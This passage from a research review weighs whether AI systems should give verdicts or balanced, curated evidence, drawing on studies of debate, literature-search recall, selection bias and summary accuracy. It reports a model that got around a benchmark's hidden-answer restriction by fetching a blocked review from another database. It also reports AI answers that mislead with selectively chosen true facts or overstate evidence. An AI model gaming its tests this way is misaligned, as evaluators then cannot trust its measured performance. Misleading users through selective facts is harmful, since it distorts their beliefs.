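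Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Participants who started with the correct answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser was wrong.

Debates and balanced answers both leave the conclusion to the user. But one AI writes both sides of a balanced answer, so the good result for debate only modestly supports balanced answers, though it suggests a way to improve them.

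Offering several possible answers without an advocate for each seems less effective. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI's confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong.

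Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, without saying which the AI preferred. On questions the AI got wrong, the majority vote of three raters was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Shi and colleagues call this comparison observational, so the help may not explain the whole gap. Neither study tested evidence on its own, but both suggest that people can adopt an AI's mistake from a set of options even when nobody tells them which to choose.

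### How often the AI has to be right

Several of these experiments made the AI wrong about half the time, or used questions that were hard for it. This is a good way to study errors, but it makes verdicts look worse than they would be in ordinary use. The published results allow a rough correction for this.

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability p, participants' expected accuracy is 84p + 37(1 − p) per cent. When p is about 0.70, this equals the 70.1% they achieved with debate. If the adviser were right more often than that, people would do better listening to it than watching the debate.

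The house price experiment gives a similar threshold. Showing evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by 6.6 points. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had chosen the correct price, showing evidence would produce more correct answers only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time.

Both calculations assume that people would react to a more accurate AI in the same way, but they might well trust it more. That would increase both the benefit of its correct verdicts and the harm of its wrong ones. The thresholds are rough, but they suggest that withholding a verdict improves accuracy mainly on questions where the AI is unreliable, such as the 280 items in the DeepMind study. On questions that an AI nearly always gets right, the case for balanced answers would have to rest on something other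 than accuracy, such as the value of weighing evidence for oneself.

### Misleading people with mostly true statements

None of the experiments so far gave people a faulty selection of accurate evidence from an AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closest in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. In one experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

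With the instruction, the AI that argued for the theories still raised belief by an average of 4.6 points out of 100, compared with 11.9 points for the same model without it. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of its claims as false with the instruction and 22.8% without it. The effect on belief fell partly because the AI ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. In those where it argued in favour, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the instruction.

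Some false claims remained and may explain part of the rise in belief. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI misled people by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

The same instruction barely affected the AI that argued against the theories, which lowered belief in them by 11.0 points. Accurate evidence thus favored the side that was usually right, as defenders of evidence would hope. But the experiment can't separate the effect of selected facts from that of a verdict, because the AI openly took a side in every version.

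### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would introduce one kind of error at a time and measure how much it changes the views of people who see a verdict and people who see curated evidence. The school week would make a good subject, and the experiment could use twenty invented studies so that no participant has already read them. The researchers would know what all twenty found and what a careful reader should conclude.

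Selection errors need to be split into search errors, which affect both the verdict and the evidence shown, and display errors, which affect only the evidence shown.

| Error | What the evidence group sees | What the verdict group sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four studies with little effect, one with a loss | "Probably little difference" |
| Search | The only six studies the AI found, three on each side | "Researchers are evenly divided" |
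| Display | Three studies on each side, chosen from all twenty | "Probably little difference" |
| Summary | Five studies, two of them wrongly reported as losses | "Probably little difference" |
| Verdict | Four studies with little effect, one with a loss | "Probably lowers scores" |

In the summary row, the verdict stays the same because a clear majority of the twenty studies would still find little effect even if two were misread. A worse misreading could change the verdict, so the researchers should have an AI write the verdicts from the faulty material instead of guessing what it would conclude. A third group could see the evidence and the verdict together, to test whether good evidence helps people reject a bad verdict or whether they follow the verdict anyway, as in the DeepMind study. A fourth group, given no AI answer, would show what people believe without help.

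Participants would state how likely they think it is that a four-day week lowers scores. The effect of an error is the difference in average belief between people who saw the faulty answer and people who saw the answer without errors in the same format. The researchers should also check how close each group comes to the right belief when the answer has no errors.

Researchers would have to keep the wording the same while changing the selection. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) offer a way to check this in *JANUS*. They gave AI models fixed sets of three favourable and three unfavourable facts, then scored the answers separately for selection, emphasis, order, loss of numbers and framing. The selection score is the share of favourable facts that an answer includes minus the share of unfavourable ones. For the school week, four studies with little effect and one with a loss would score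 4/16 − 1/4 = 0, while the three-and-three display would score 3/16 − 3/4, or about −0.56. Researchers could vary this score while holding the other four as steady as possible.

Comparing the two formats overall requires multiplying the effect of each type of error by how often it occurs. Suppose that, in every 100 answers, 10 have search errors, 15 have display errors, 10 have summary errors and 5 have verdict errors. Suppose also that these errors move the evidence group by 12, 12, 6 and 0 points respectively, and the verdict group by 12, 0, 2 and 25. The average damage per answer is then 3.6 points for evidence and 2.65 for verdicts, which would support the reversal claim. If only 3 answers in 100 had display errors, the evidence figure would fall to about 2.2, making curated evidence the safer format. Which format is safer could therefore depend on how often AI systems make each type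 of error, even if people's reactions to the errors stay the same.

Part of the experiment should also let participants open the papers and question the AI, and should run long enough for them to gain practice. The raters in the DeepMind study stopped benefiting from evidence once they had experience. With practice, people reading balanced answers might learn to ask how many studies the AI left out, or they might get used to the format and stop wondering what is missing.

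## How complete and even AI selections of studies are

More research has measured how often AI systems miss relevant studies than how often they show an unrepresentative few. To measure missed studies, researchers take a question that experts have already reviewed and calculate the AI's recall, which is the share of the experts' studies that it finds or lists. An AI that showed the parent five of the twenty school week studies would have a recall of 25%.

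### Where studies drop out

Even if the search index contains the study on teaching hours, the AI has to write a query that matches it, and the search engine has to rank it high enough for the AI to notice. The AI then has to open the study, which may be impossible if the publisher blocks access, and choose it as one of the few to include in the answer.

The wording of a query can determine whether an AI sees a paper. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an AI 540 questions that each described one paper. When the AI searched with the whole question, the right paper appeared in the results for 38% of the questions, compared with 88% when it used short keyword queries. Yet the share of correct answers rose only from 18% to 25%, because the AI often passed over the right paper. In 47% of the cases where that paper first appeared among the top five results, the AI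 never tried to look inside it. Li and Zhao then made the AI look inside a result before searching again or answering. It made 27% more attempts to read papers, but these reached the right paper on only eight more questions, and accuracy stayed the same.

Conventional searches miss papers too. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a carefully developed keyword search of two databases that missed about one in seven of the papers already known to be relevant. These were mainly foundational papers and papers that don't use the field's usual terms. A search for four-day weeks could likewise miss a study of "compressed instructional calendars".

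Gaps in an AI's index seem to cause fewer missed studies than failures in searching and screening. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, compared Elicit, an AI research assistant, with four published reviews. Elicit missed 125 of the 195 publications that the reviews had included. It found but rejected 34 of these and never found the other 91, although 76 of those 91 were in its index. Some of its decisions looked arbitrary. For example, it accepted one of two copies of the same paper in its index and rejected the other.

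An article's accessibility and age also affect whether an AI finds it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared several AI tools with a 102-article review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The tools reached some publishers' articles far more readily than others' and found recent articles more often than old ones. They still found most, if not all, of the most important articles.

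An AI search can find most of the relevant studies and the final list can still leave many out. For *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 422 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and tested AI systems on 86 of them. The best search method put 92% of the relevant articles into a pool of 200 for the AI to read, but the AI's reports listed only about half of the relevant articles. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only relevant articles and set no limit on how many it could list, it listed just 48%. It may have applied the eligibility rules too strictly or stopped after what seemed like enough.

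Searching was the bigger obstacle in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tested whether AI agents could find papers likely to inspire new research. An agent's searches missed about half of the target papers. The first query found about two-thirds of the rest, and follow-up queries added few.

In the terms of the proposed school week experiment, a paper that no query finds is a search error, and a paper that the AI reads but doesn't list is a display error. Display errors do more harm to curated evidence than to a verdict.

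### How much AI systems find

Generative AI performed poorly in early evaluations of literature searching. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research published up to January 2025 and found three such evaluations, with recall between 4% and 32%.

The test closest to ordinary use is *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (July 2026). Liu, Jin and colleagues took questions from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough reviews of medical research. They put each question to three chatbots four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher. The average answer cited 39% of the studies in the matching review. GPT-5.5 did best at 63%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 17%. Much of the difference came from the number of studies cited, about 16 per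 answer for GPT-5.5 and about 4 for Gemini. Answers to self-described researchers cited 43% of the relevant studies, compared with 36% for self-described patients.

Other tests used deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven of them on finding the papers cited in 72 well-known surveys of research on language models. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) used a narrower task, finding 19 known references on calcium binding, and the best agent still missed about half. Specialised systems can do much better. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built TrialMind for medical reviews, and it found most of the studies in a set of 100.

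| What the AI had to find | Systems | Date | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications in four reviews | Elicit Pro | February–March 2025 | 26–69% | Lau and Golder |
| Studies in 100 medical reviews | TrialMind | August 2025 | 71–83% | Wang and colleagues |
| Papers cited in 72 surveys | Seven deep research agents | January 2026 | 21% at best | *TaxoBench* |
| Articles in 86 meta-analyses | GPT-5.4 and others, with a fixed collection | June 2026 | 27–51% | Xie and colleagues |
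| Studies in 20 Cochrane reviews | Three chatbots | July 2026 | 17–63% | Liu and colleagues |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tasks differ so much. They may also understate what the newest models can find.

### Are expert lists a fair standard?

A low score is a problem only if the experts' list is a good standard, and *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. A language model acting as judge rated only 51% of the papers that human authors had cited as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those chosen by the best automated ranking systems. Authors also cite software and foundational work, and a reader loses little if an AI leaves these out. In the same study, a deeper search process raised recall about tenfold over ordinary keyword searching, so some low scores may reflect shallow searches that developers can improve.

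The judge may rate the automated systems too highly, since both probably favor papers whose text closely matches the topic. The criticism weakens the *TaxoBench* result much more than the Cochrane comparison, because surveys cite papers for many reasons, while Cochrane reviewers include a study only if it meets written criteria.

However, Elicit found 11 eligible publications that the four reviews had missed. Lau and Golder estimated the reviews' average recall at 94.5%, but they could count only publications that Elicit or the reviews had found, so the true figure may be lower.

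### Asking the same question again

An AI can cite very different web addresses when asked the same question again, which suggests that its selection depends on more than the literature. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but two reports usually shared only one or two. The median overlap, the number of addresses in both reports divided by the number in either, was just over 1%. This figure is probably an extreme case, because different addresses can lead to the same source or support the same claim, and the study tested only one question on one system.

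The chatbots in the Cochrane test were much more consistent. By the same measure, the relevant studies in repeated answers overlapped by 80% for GPT-5.5, 61% for Claude and 56% for Gemini. A medical question with perhaps twenty eligible trials leaves less room for variation than an open question about cybersecurity. But results can vary even when there are few studies to find. In the calcium-binding test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% of the 19 references in its worst run and 74% in its best.

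Some of the variation starts with the first query. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes a company's question-answering system that made four searches for a question in one run and three different searches for the same question in another. Its answers still usually had the same meaning. Pykälä and Kaski also found that their reports overlapped more in the organisations and other names they mentioned than in the sources they cited.

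An AI's answers may therefore be more consistent than the evidence it shows. This could be because many sources support the same answer, in which case it hardly matters which ones the user sees. Or the AI may draw its answer from its training and then find sources that fit, which would make the sources a poor guide to the literature. Neither study shows which explanation applies, and neither tested verdicts on disputed questions.

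Repeating a question can reveal that a list was incomplete, but lists that agree may all leave out the same studies. All the Cochrane answers combined missed 26% of the relevant studies.

### When a short list is still a fair one

An incomplete selection of studies can still reflect which way a literature leans, and a random one usually would. If an AI picked five of the twenty school week studies at random, there would be only about a 3% chance that most of the five showed a loss.

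High recall is still valuable because it limits how misleading the selection can be. An AI that shows eighteen of the twenty studies will, at worst, show fourteen with little effect and four with a loss. An AI that shows eight, close to the average recall in the Cochrane test, could include all four losses and four of the others, making the evidence look evenly split.

Rapid reviews save time by searching less thoroughly, which can change their results. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applied various shortcuts to 2,512 meta-analyses. Searching only PubMed, a large medical database, caused no important change in the combined result in 81% of cases. This fell to 46% when studies with fewer than 100 people were excluded, and to 34% when only the largest trial was kept. In some of the other cases, no data remained.

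Completeness also depends on the subject. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* compared nine rapid reviews on three topics with full Cochrane reviews, and seven would have reached the same conclusion. The other two were both on the one public health topic, where the shorter search found too little evidence to support a conclusion. Elicit's recall was also lowest on the two public health reviews, at about 26% and 28%, and highest on a review of drugs for fertility treatment. Lau and Golder suggest that drug questions have clearer criteria. The school week is a social policy question, so it may be one of the harder cases.

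Finding more studies doesn't necessarily improve an AI's conclusions. In *MetaSyn*, a better search method raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall from 45% to 51%, but the share of its conclusions that matched the experts' direction (positive, negative or mixed) fell from 59% to 51%. The comparison covered only 86 meta-analyses, so the fall could be due to chance. Across all twelve combinations of system and search method, the share ranged from 51% to 62% and had no clear connection to recall.

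### Which studies AI systems favour

In the Cochrane test, the chatbots tended to cite larger trials. The relevant studies that at least one chatbot cited had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for those that none cited. After accounting for a study's age, citation rate and free availability, Liu and colleagues found that each doubling in size raised the odds of citation by 50%. This tendency may often help, since large trials tend to give more precise results, but it would hurt the parent if the study on teaching hours were small.

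AI systems may also favour famous and freely available work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined citations from ten models and found that 77–92% of those it could confirm were open access, compared with roughly 50–55% of published research. For each of two GPT-5 models, the median cited paper had itself been cited more than 1,000 times. But in the Cochrane test, neither open access nor citation rate was a significant predictor, though citation rate came close.

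In contrast, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) links scientists' AI use to reading more books and citing newer, less-cited work. The findings may be compatible, because a model working from memory may name famous papers, while a search can bring up obscure ones, and scientists can choose among the results.

These preferences don't necessarily favour either side of the school week question, but searching by abstract might. *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* examines the risk that abstracts emphasise positive findings and leave out others. A study might measure attendance and test scores, find a change only in attendance, and not mention scores in its abstract. An AI searching abstracts for effects on scores would miss that study, and the studies it found would make losses look more common than they are.

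The user's guess can also skew the selection. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a hypothesis before they searched. One model still found about as much counter-evidence, but it opened that evidence less often and became less accurate. When researchers told another model, Qwen, to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis, it opened counter-evidence 22.5 percentage points more often and its accuracy rose by 23 points. Telling it to open at least one source for each possible answer barely changed its accuracy. A parent who asks "Why do four-day weeks hurt test scores?" might therefore get a different selection from one who asks whether they do.

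The language of a question can affect which rival claims an AI's answer mentions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,896 answers from eleven models to questions in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Fewer than 5% of all answers presented one claimant as settled fact and named no rival, but which rivals they named varied with the language. The models named Alexander Popov as a claimant to the invention of radio in 85% of answers to Russian questions, but in only about half of answers in other languages. They named his rival Guglielmo Marconi in nearly every answer in every language.

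### Balancing the evidence

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's sources are accurate but lean one way. They used 210 contested questions with no widely accepted answer. For each question, they added documents arguing for only one side to the AI's collection. Human annotators checked a sample of 252 documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all of them.

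A separate model scored each answer +1 for supporting the proposition, −1 for opposing it and 0 for being neutral. When the added documents made up about 6% of the debate material on a topic, the average score moved to +0.115 or −0.129, depending on which side the documents favoured. At about 19%, the scores were +0.373 and −0.325. A score of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 in every 100 answers. Four other models leaned in the same directions.

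The AI read five documents before each answer, and Yang and colleagues tried several ways of choosing them:

| Documents given to the AI | Score with added documents in favour | Score with added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top twenty | +0.330 | −0.234 |
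| Five with varied content | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against and one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Two for, two against and one neutral, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction did little on its own because it couldn't supply missing arguments. Random choice did little because the top twenty results already leaned one way. Choosing documents with varied content let in fewer of the added documents than balancing did. But when those documents argued against the proposition, it left a larger lean, because documents can make different points and still support the same side.

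Balancing also improved answers when nobody had added one-sided documents. Another model's ratings of how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and accuracy changed little.

This method treats a score of zero as the ideal, which makes sense for questions with no accepted answer. For the school week, the AI would get two studies that found a loss and two that found little effect, however the literature divided. A factual question needs a proportionate quota, such as four to one, but the AI can't set one without knowing how the whole literature divides, and its own search may be too incomplete to show that. A good systematic review, if one exists, could supply the proportions, but Liu and colleagues told their chatbots not to use reviews, so their results don't show how much this would help.

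## Whether AI reports studies as reliably as it judges them

An AI that finds good studies on four-day weeks can still describe them badly. If it judges studies better than it reports them, its verdict could be safer to trust than its summaries, even though reaching a verdict involves more steps that can go wrong. Researchers have measured both abilities, but seldom on the same questions.

### Questions that nobody had studied

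Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, did test both on the same questions. The 40 main questions came from highly rated papers at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the right answer to "Has anyone studied this?" was no. One question was whether a language model can predict what personal information someone will share from a few of their past decisions.

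Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to every question twice, in separate sessions. For the ordinary answer, the model replied to a researcher who was about to start a project and wanted to know whether anyone had already studied the question. For the forced judgement, the model saw the papers it had found for its ordinary answer and had to say yes or no to whether the question had been studied. Two AI models sorted the ordinary answers into three categories: studied, open or hedged. The reporting gap is the percentage of forced judgements that were "no" minus the percentage of ordinary answers that plainly described the question as open.

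| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in the ordinary answer | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 points |

The ordinary answers rarely claimed that someone had already studied the exact question. More often they called the question open but described most of the work as already done in earlier papers. On the privacy question, Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history, but Sol's forced judgement from the same papers was no.

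A model could get all 40 questions right by always saying no, so Zyskind also used questions that published papers answer. On a mixture of studied and open questions, the forced judgements were 89–99% accurate. When the answering paper was available, the models reported it plainly in 88–100% of their ordinary answers. The models were mostly unclear when a question was open but closely related papers existed. Replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%.

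The models also misdescribed individual papers. In their ordinary answers to the 40 questions, they made 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one important part, such as the method or the outcome. An independent check found 34 of these claims wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, also did the independent check, but the other models rejected nearly as large a share of their own wrong claims (25 of 28).

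The 43 descriptions were only the boldest ones, so they don't show that four-fifths of all the descriptions were wrong. Zyskind made a larger set of questions, mostly by altering published ones. On those questions, when papers differed in several important parts, three of the models presented about a fifth of them as near matches.

More capable models were no better at reporting. Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers, and found that capability correlated at 0.65 with accurate judgements and at 0.81 with the size of the reporting gap. The second correlation is partly due to how the gap is defined, since a model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied can't have a large gap. But more capable models also called the 40 questions open less often in their ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.75), so those answers were less clear.

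Zyskind closed most of the gap with a template that assembled a new answer from the models' own work. It put the model's forced judgement first, followed by an explanation of what the closest paper left unanswered, drawn from the model's separate check of that paper. This raised Astra's plain reporting from 8% to 95%. Asking the models to begin with their judgement helped much less. When all six models had the same papers, that request raised plain reporting only from 52% to 63%, because the descriptions that followed still made the question sound partly answered. The template raised it to 92%, but it also repeats any mistake in the judgement.

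### How far the reporting gap supports the reversal claim

The reversal claim depends on cases in which an AI's account of the evidence is less trustworthy than its verdict, and Zyskind found many. A parent could face a similar problem when asking whether anyone has studied how four-day school weeks affect children with dyslexia. If the AI replied that a study of pupils with disabilities had largely settled the matter, the parent would be worse off than if it had just said "no".

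However, an ordinary answer includes both a statement about whether the question is open and descriptions of papers, and the 90-point gap measures only how plainly the answer conveys that the question is open. The gap therefore doesn't compare a verdict with curated evidence. The 34 wrong descriptions are more relevant to a balanced answer, but they don't show that an AI's verdicts are safer in everyday use, because people normally receive the ordinary answer and not the forced judgement. Asking directly for a verdict may not help, since Astra's gap grew to 98 points when Zyskind asked "Is this research question novel?"

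The questions were also about novelty, mostly in machine learning. An AI can compare a paper with a question part by part to decide whether the paper answers it. But it has to weigh conflicting studies to decide whether four-day school weeks lower test scores, and it could be much worse at that.

Zyskind used other AI models as readers, so it is unclear how much the hedging would harm people. After a hedged answer, 84% of these models advised the researcher to explain what the project added to earlier work, compared with 23% after a plain one. But they recommended dropping the project only once in 240 answers, and their estimates of whether someone had already studied the question were close to those of the original models. The rebuilt answers had mixed effects on their advice.

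The separate checks suggest that the models could identify what the papers covered but did not use that ability when writing. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by adding the checks, which might make the system better at curating evidence even if its judgment did not improve.

### AI conclusions compared with Cochrane reviews

The models' verdicts look much weaker on medical evidence. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built SciConBench, a test that had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. Each question comes from the objectives of a Cochrane review, and the reviewers' conclusion is the reference answer. The AI searches for evidence and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. Software then breaks both conclusions into single facts and compares them.

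Factual precision is the share of the AI's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicts. Factual recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the AI's conclusion covers. Suppose an AI states twenty facts, of which the review supports ten and contradicts two. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it also covers four of the reviewers' ten facts, its recall is 0.4. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here it is 2 × 0.45 × 0.4 / (0.45 + 0.4), or about 0.42.

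An AI could score well by finding the Cochrane review and copying its conclusion. To prevent this, the test hides pages from Cochrane's database, search results with "Cochrane" in the title, and anything published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around these restrictions by fetching a review from another database with an identifier it remembered, and the researchers had to close the loophole. The restrictions lowered the score of OpenAI's o3-deep-research from 0.508 to 0.337.

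In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models on 185 recent reviews, with existing reviews hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score, 0.411, and the others scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall, 0.481, but the lowest precision, 0.264. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 on a sample of earlier reviews, so a high score is possible, but this doesn't measure how well experts would do if they started from scratch.

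A model can have low precision even if most of what it wrote was true, because the test counts a fact as unsupported if it appears in neither the review's abstract nor its plain-language summary. In the original test of eight systems, the reviews contradicted only about 4–8% of the AI's facts. But because each conclusion contained many facts, 45–84% of the conclusions had at least one contradiction, depending on the system and the tools it had.

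Jung and colleagues also tested three tools that people already use, this time without hiding the reviews.

| Tool | F1 score | Share of the reviewers' facts covered | Conclusions with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 35% | 59% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 34% | 56% |
| OpenEvidence, which is for clinicians | 0.522 | 52% | 51% |

These tools could have found the reviews, so missing evidence can't explain the low scores. In 20 logs of AI agents at work, Jung and colleagues found that 18 contained failures in combining evidence, while only 6 contained failures in finding or choosing sources. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, or reported effect sizes that weren't in any of their sources. In another analysis, o3-deep-research concluded that early open surgery for a type of brain haemorrhage did not significantly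 improve survival or recovery. According to the review, surgery to remove the clot may improve both.

This is evidence against a general version of the reversal claim, because a verdict adds the step of drawing the evidence together. Still, a paragraph with dozens of facts is very different from a bare verdict, since it could leave out half of what the reviewers said and still be right that a treatment probably makes little difference. But in the test by Xie and colleagues, AI systems often disagreed with experts even about the direction of the evidence. Chatbots also leave out most of the studies in a typical Cochrane review, so people asking medical questions have reason to be cautious whether a chatbot gives a verdict or presents the evidence.

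### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Even when summarizing a single study, an AI may make the result sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that dropped limits on who a finding applied to, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One study found that dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

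Summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 had broader conclusions than the original abstracts in 26–73% of cases, while those by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary.

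Those models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Peters and Chin-Yee also used a strict measure. They counted changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" as broadening the claim, and didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader version.

Newer systems still overstate their evidence, at least when they combine sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI research reports with the documents the reports cited. One AI agent looked for support, another looked for qualifications and counterevidence, and a judge scored each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, with 3 or more counted as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored at least 3, compared with just over half of Claude Opus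 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Across all four sets, no system had a rate below 22%.

These conclusions resemble verdicts more than summaries of single studies. An AI that read all twenty school week studies and concluded that "four-day weeks do not affect test scores" would make this kind of mistake, because it would hide the four studies that found a loss. The parent would correctly learn which way the evidence leans but be too sure of it. Six separate summaries might at least show that researchers disagree.

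Some overstatement may come from reading only part of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The test covered one model and a few journals, and the problem was less of a concern in the social sciences, where most research on school weeks belongs. Checking the cited papers in full instead of relying on abstracts also helped Astra in Zyskind's experiment, raising the share of rebuilt answers that plainly called a question open from 62% to 92%.

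But reading more is only part of the solution. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna was among the systems that overstated their evidence least, even though it opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### Where citation errors begin

Many research tools divide the work among several AI agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems of this kind on 20 research tasks. They compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, which let them trace an error to the agent that introduced it.

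The results for one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, show how much the task matters.

| Task | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Extracting a passage from one document | 3.8% |
| Summarising all the documents found for a query | 62.0% |
| Writing research notes from the search results | 70.8% |
| Writing the final report | 30.9% |

A mistake could be an unsupported statement or a citation problem. In the research notes, 79% of mistakes were unsupported statements, so more than half of the sampled sentences said things their source material didn't support. A small model wrote those notes, which may explain much of the problem. In a second system, only 0.9% of sampled sentences in summaries of single documents contained mistakes. In the third, which used a small model throughout, the figure was 14.9%.

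The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 31% of the errors in those reports were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation problems, such as a missing source or one that covered only part of a claim. A reader who can't find a claim in the cited source therefore can't conclude from that alone that the AI invented it, though the citation is still faulty.

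Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes. One replaced the research notes with passages from the pages the notes cited, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were around four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

These results favour curated evidence, because an AI can summarise six studies one at a time but has to combine them to reach a verdict. They need not conflict with Zyskind's finding that models often misdescribe single papers, because Hirsch and colleagues checked whether a summary matched its document, while Zyskind checked whether an answer correctly stated how far a paper addressed the user's question. An AI could accurately report that a study of twelve rural districts found a loss, yet mislead a parent in a large city by presenting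 it as an answer to their question.

### Reporting documents that disagree

An AI that combines sources also has to convey where they conflict. To measure this, *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into claims and labels each source document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it.

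With the school week studies, "Four-day weeks have little effect on scores" would be a conflicted claim, but "Most studies find little effect, but some find a loss" should not be. This is because the method counts a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. An AI therefore scores better on this measure when it states the disagreement in the claim itself.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web pages on contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for three-paragraph reports. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicted. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this share by only one or two percentage points. More detailed rules worked no better overall, and Qwen's figure rose to 56%.

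These percentages are hard to apply to balanced answers. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues note that if a report gives one source's finding and then another's, the method may count both statements as conflicted, even though together they describe the disagreement well. A good answer that listed the school week studies one by one could therefore score badly.

The conflict labels were more useful as feedback, and, as with Zyskind's template, a separate check helped more than an instruction. On a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly with search results alone and 86.8% when also told to pay attention to the evidence. When it received a report of the conflicts and answered again, it scored 89.0%. Among the questions where the check found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers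 to wrong ones. Three other models improved by 1 to 2.5 points.

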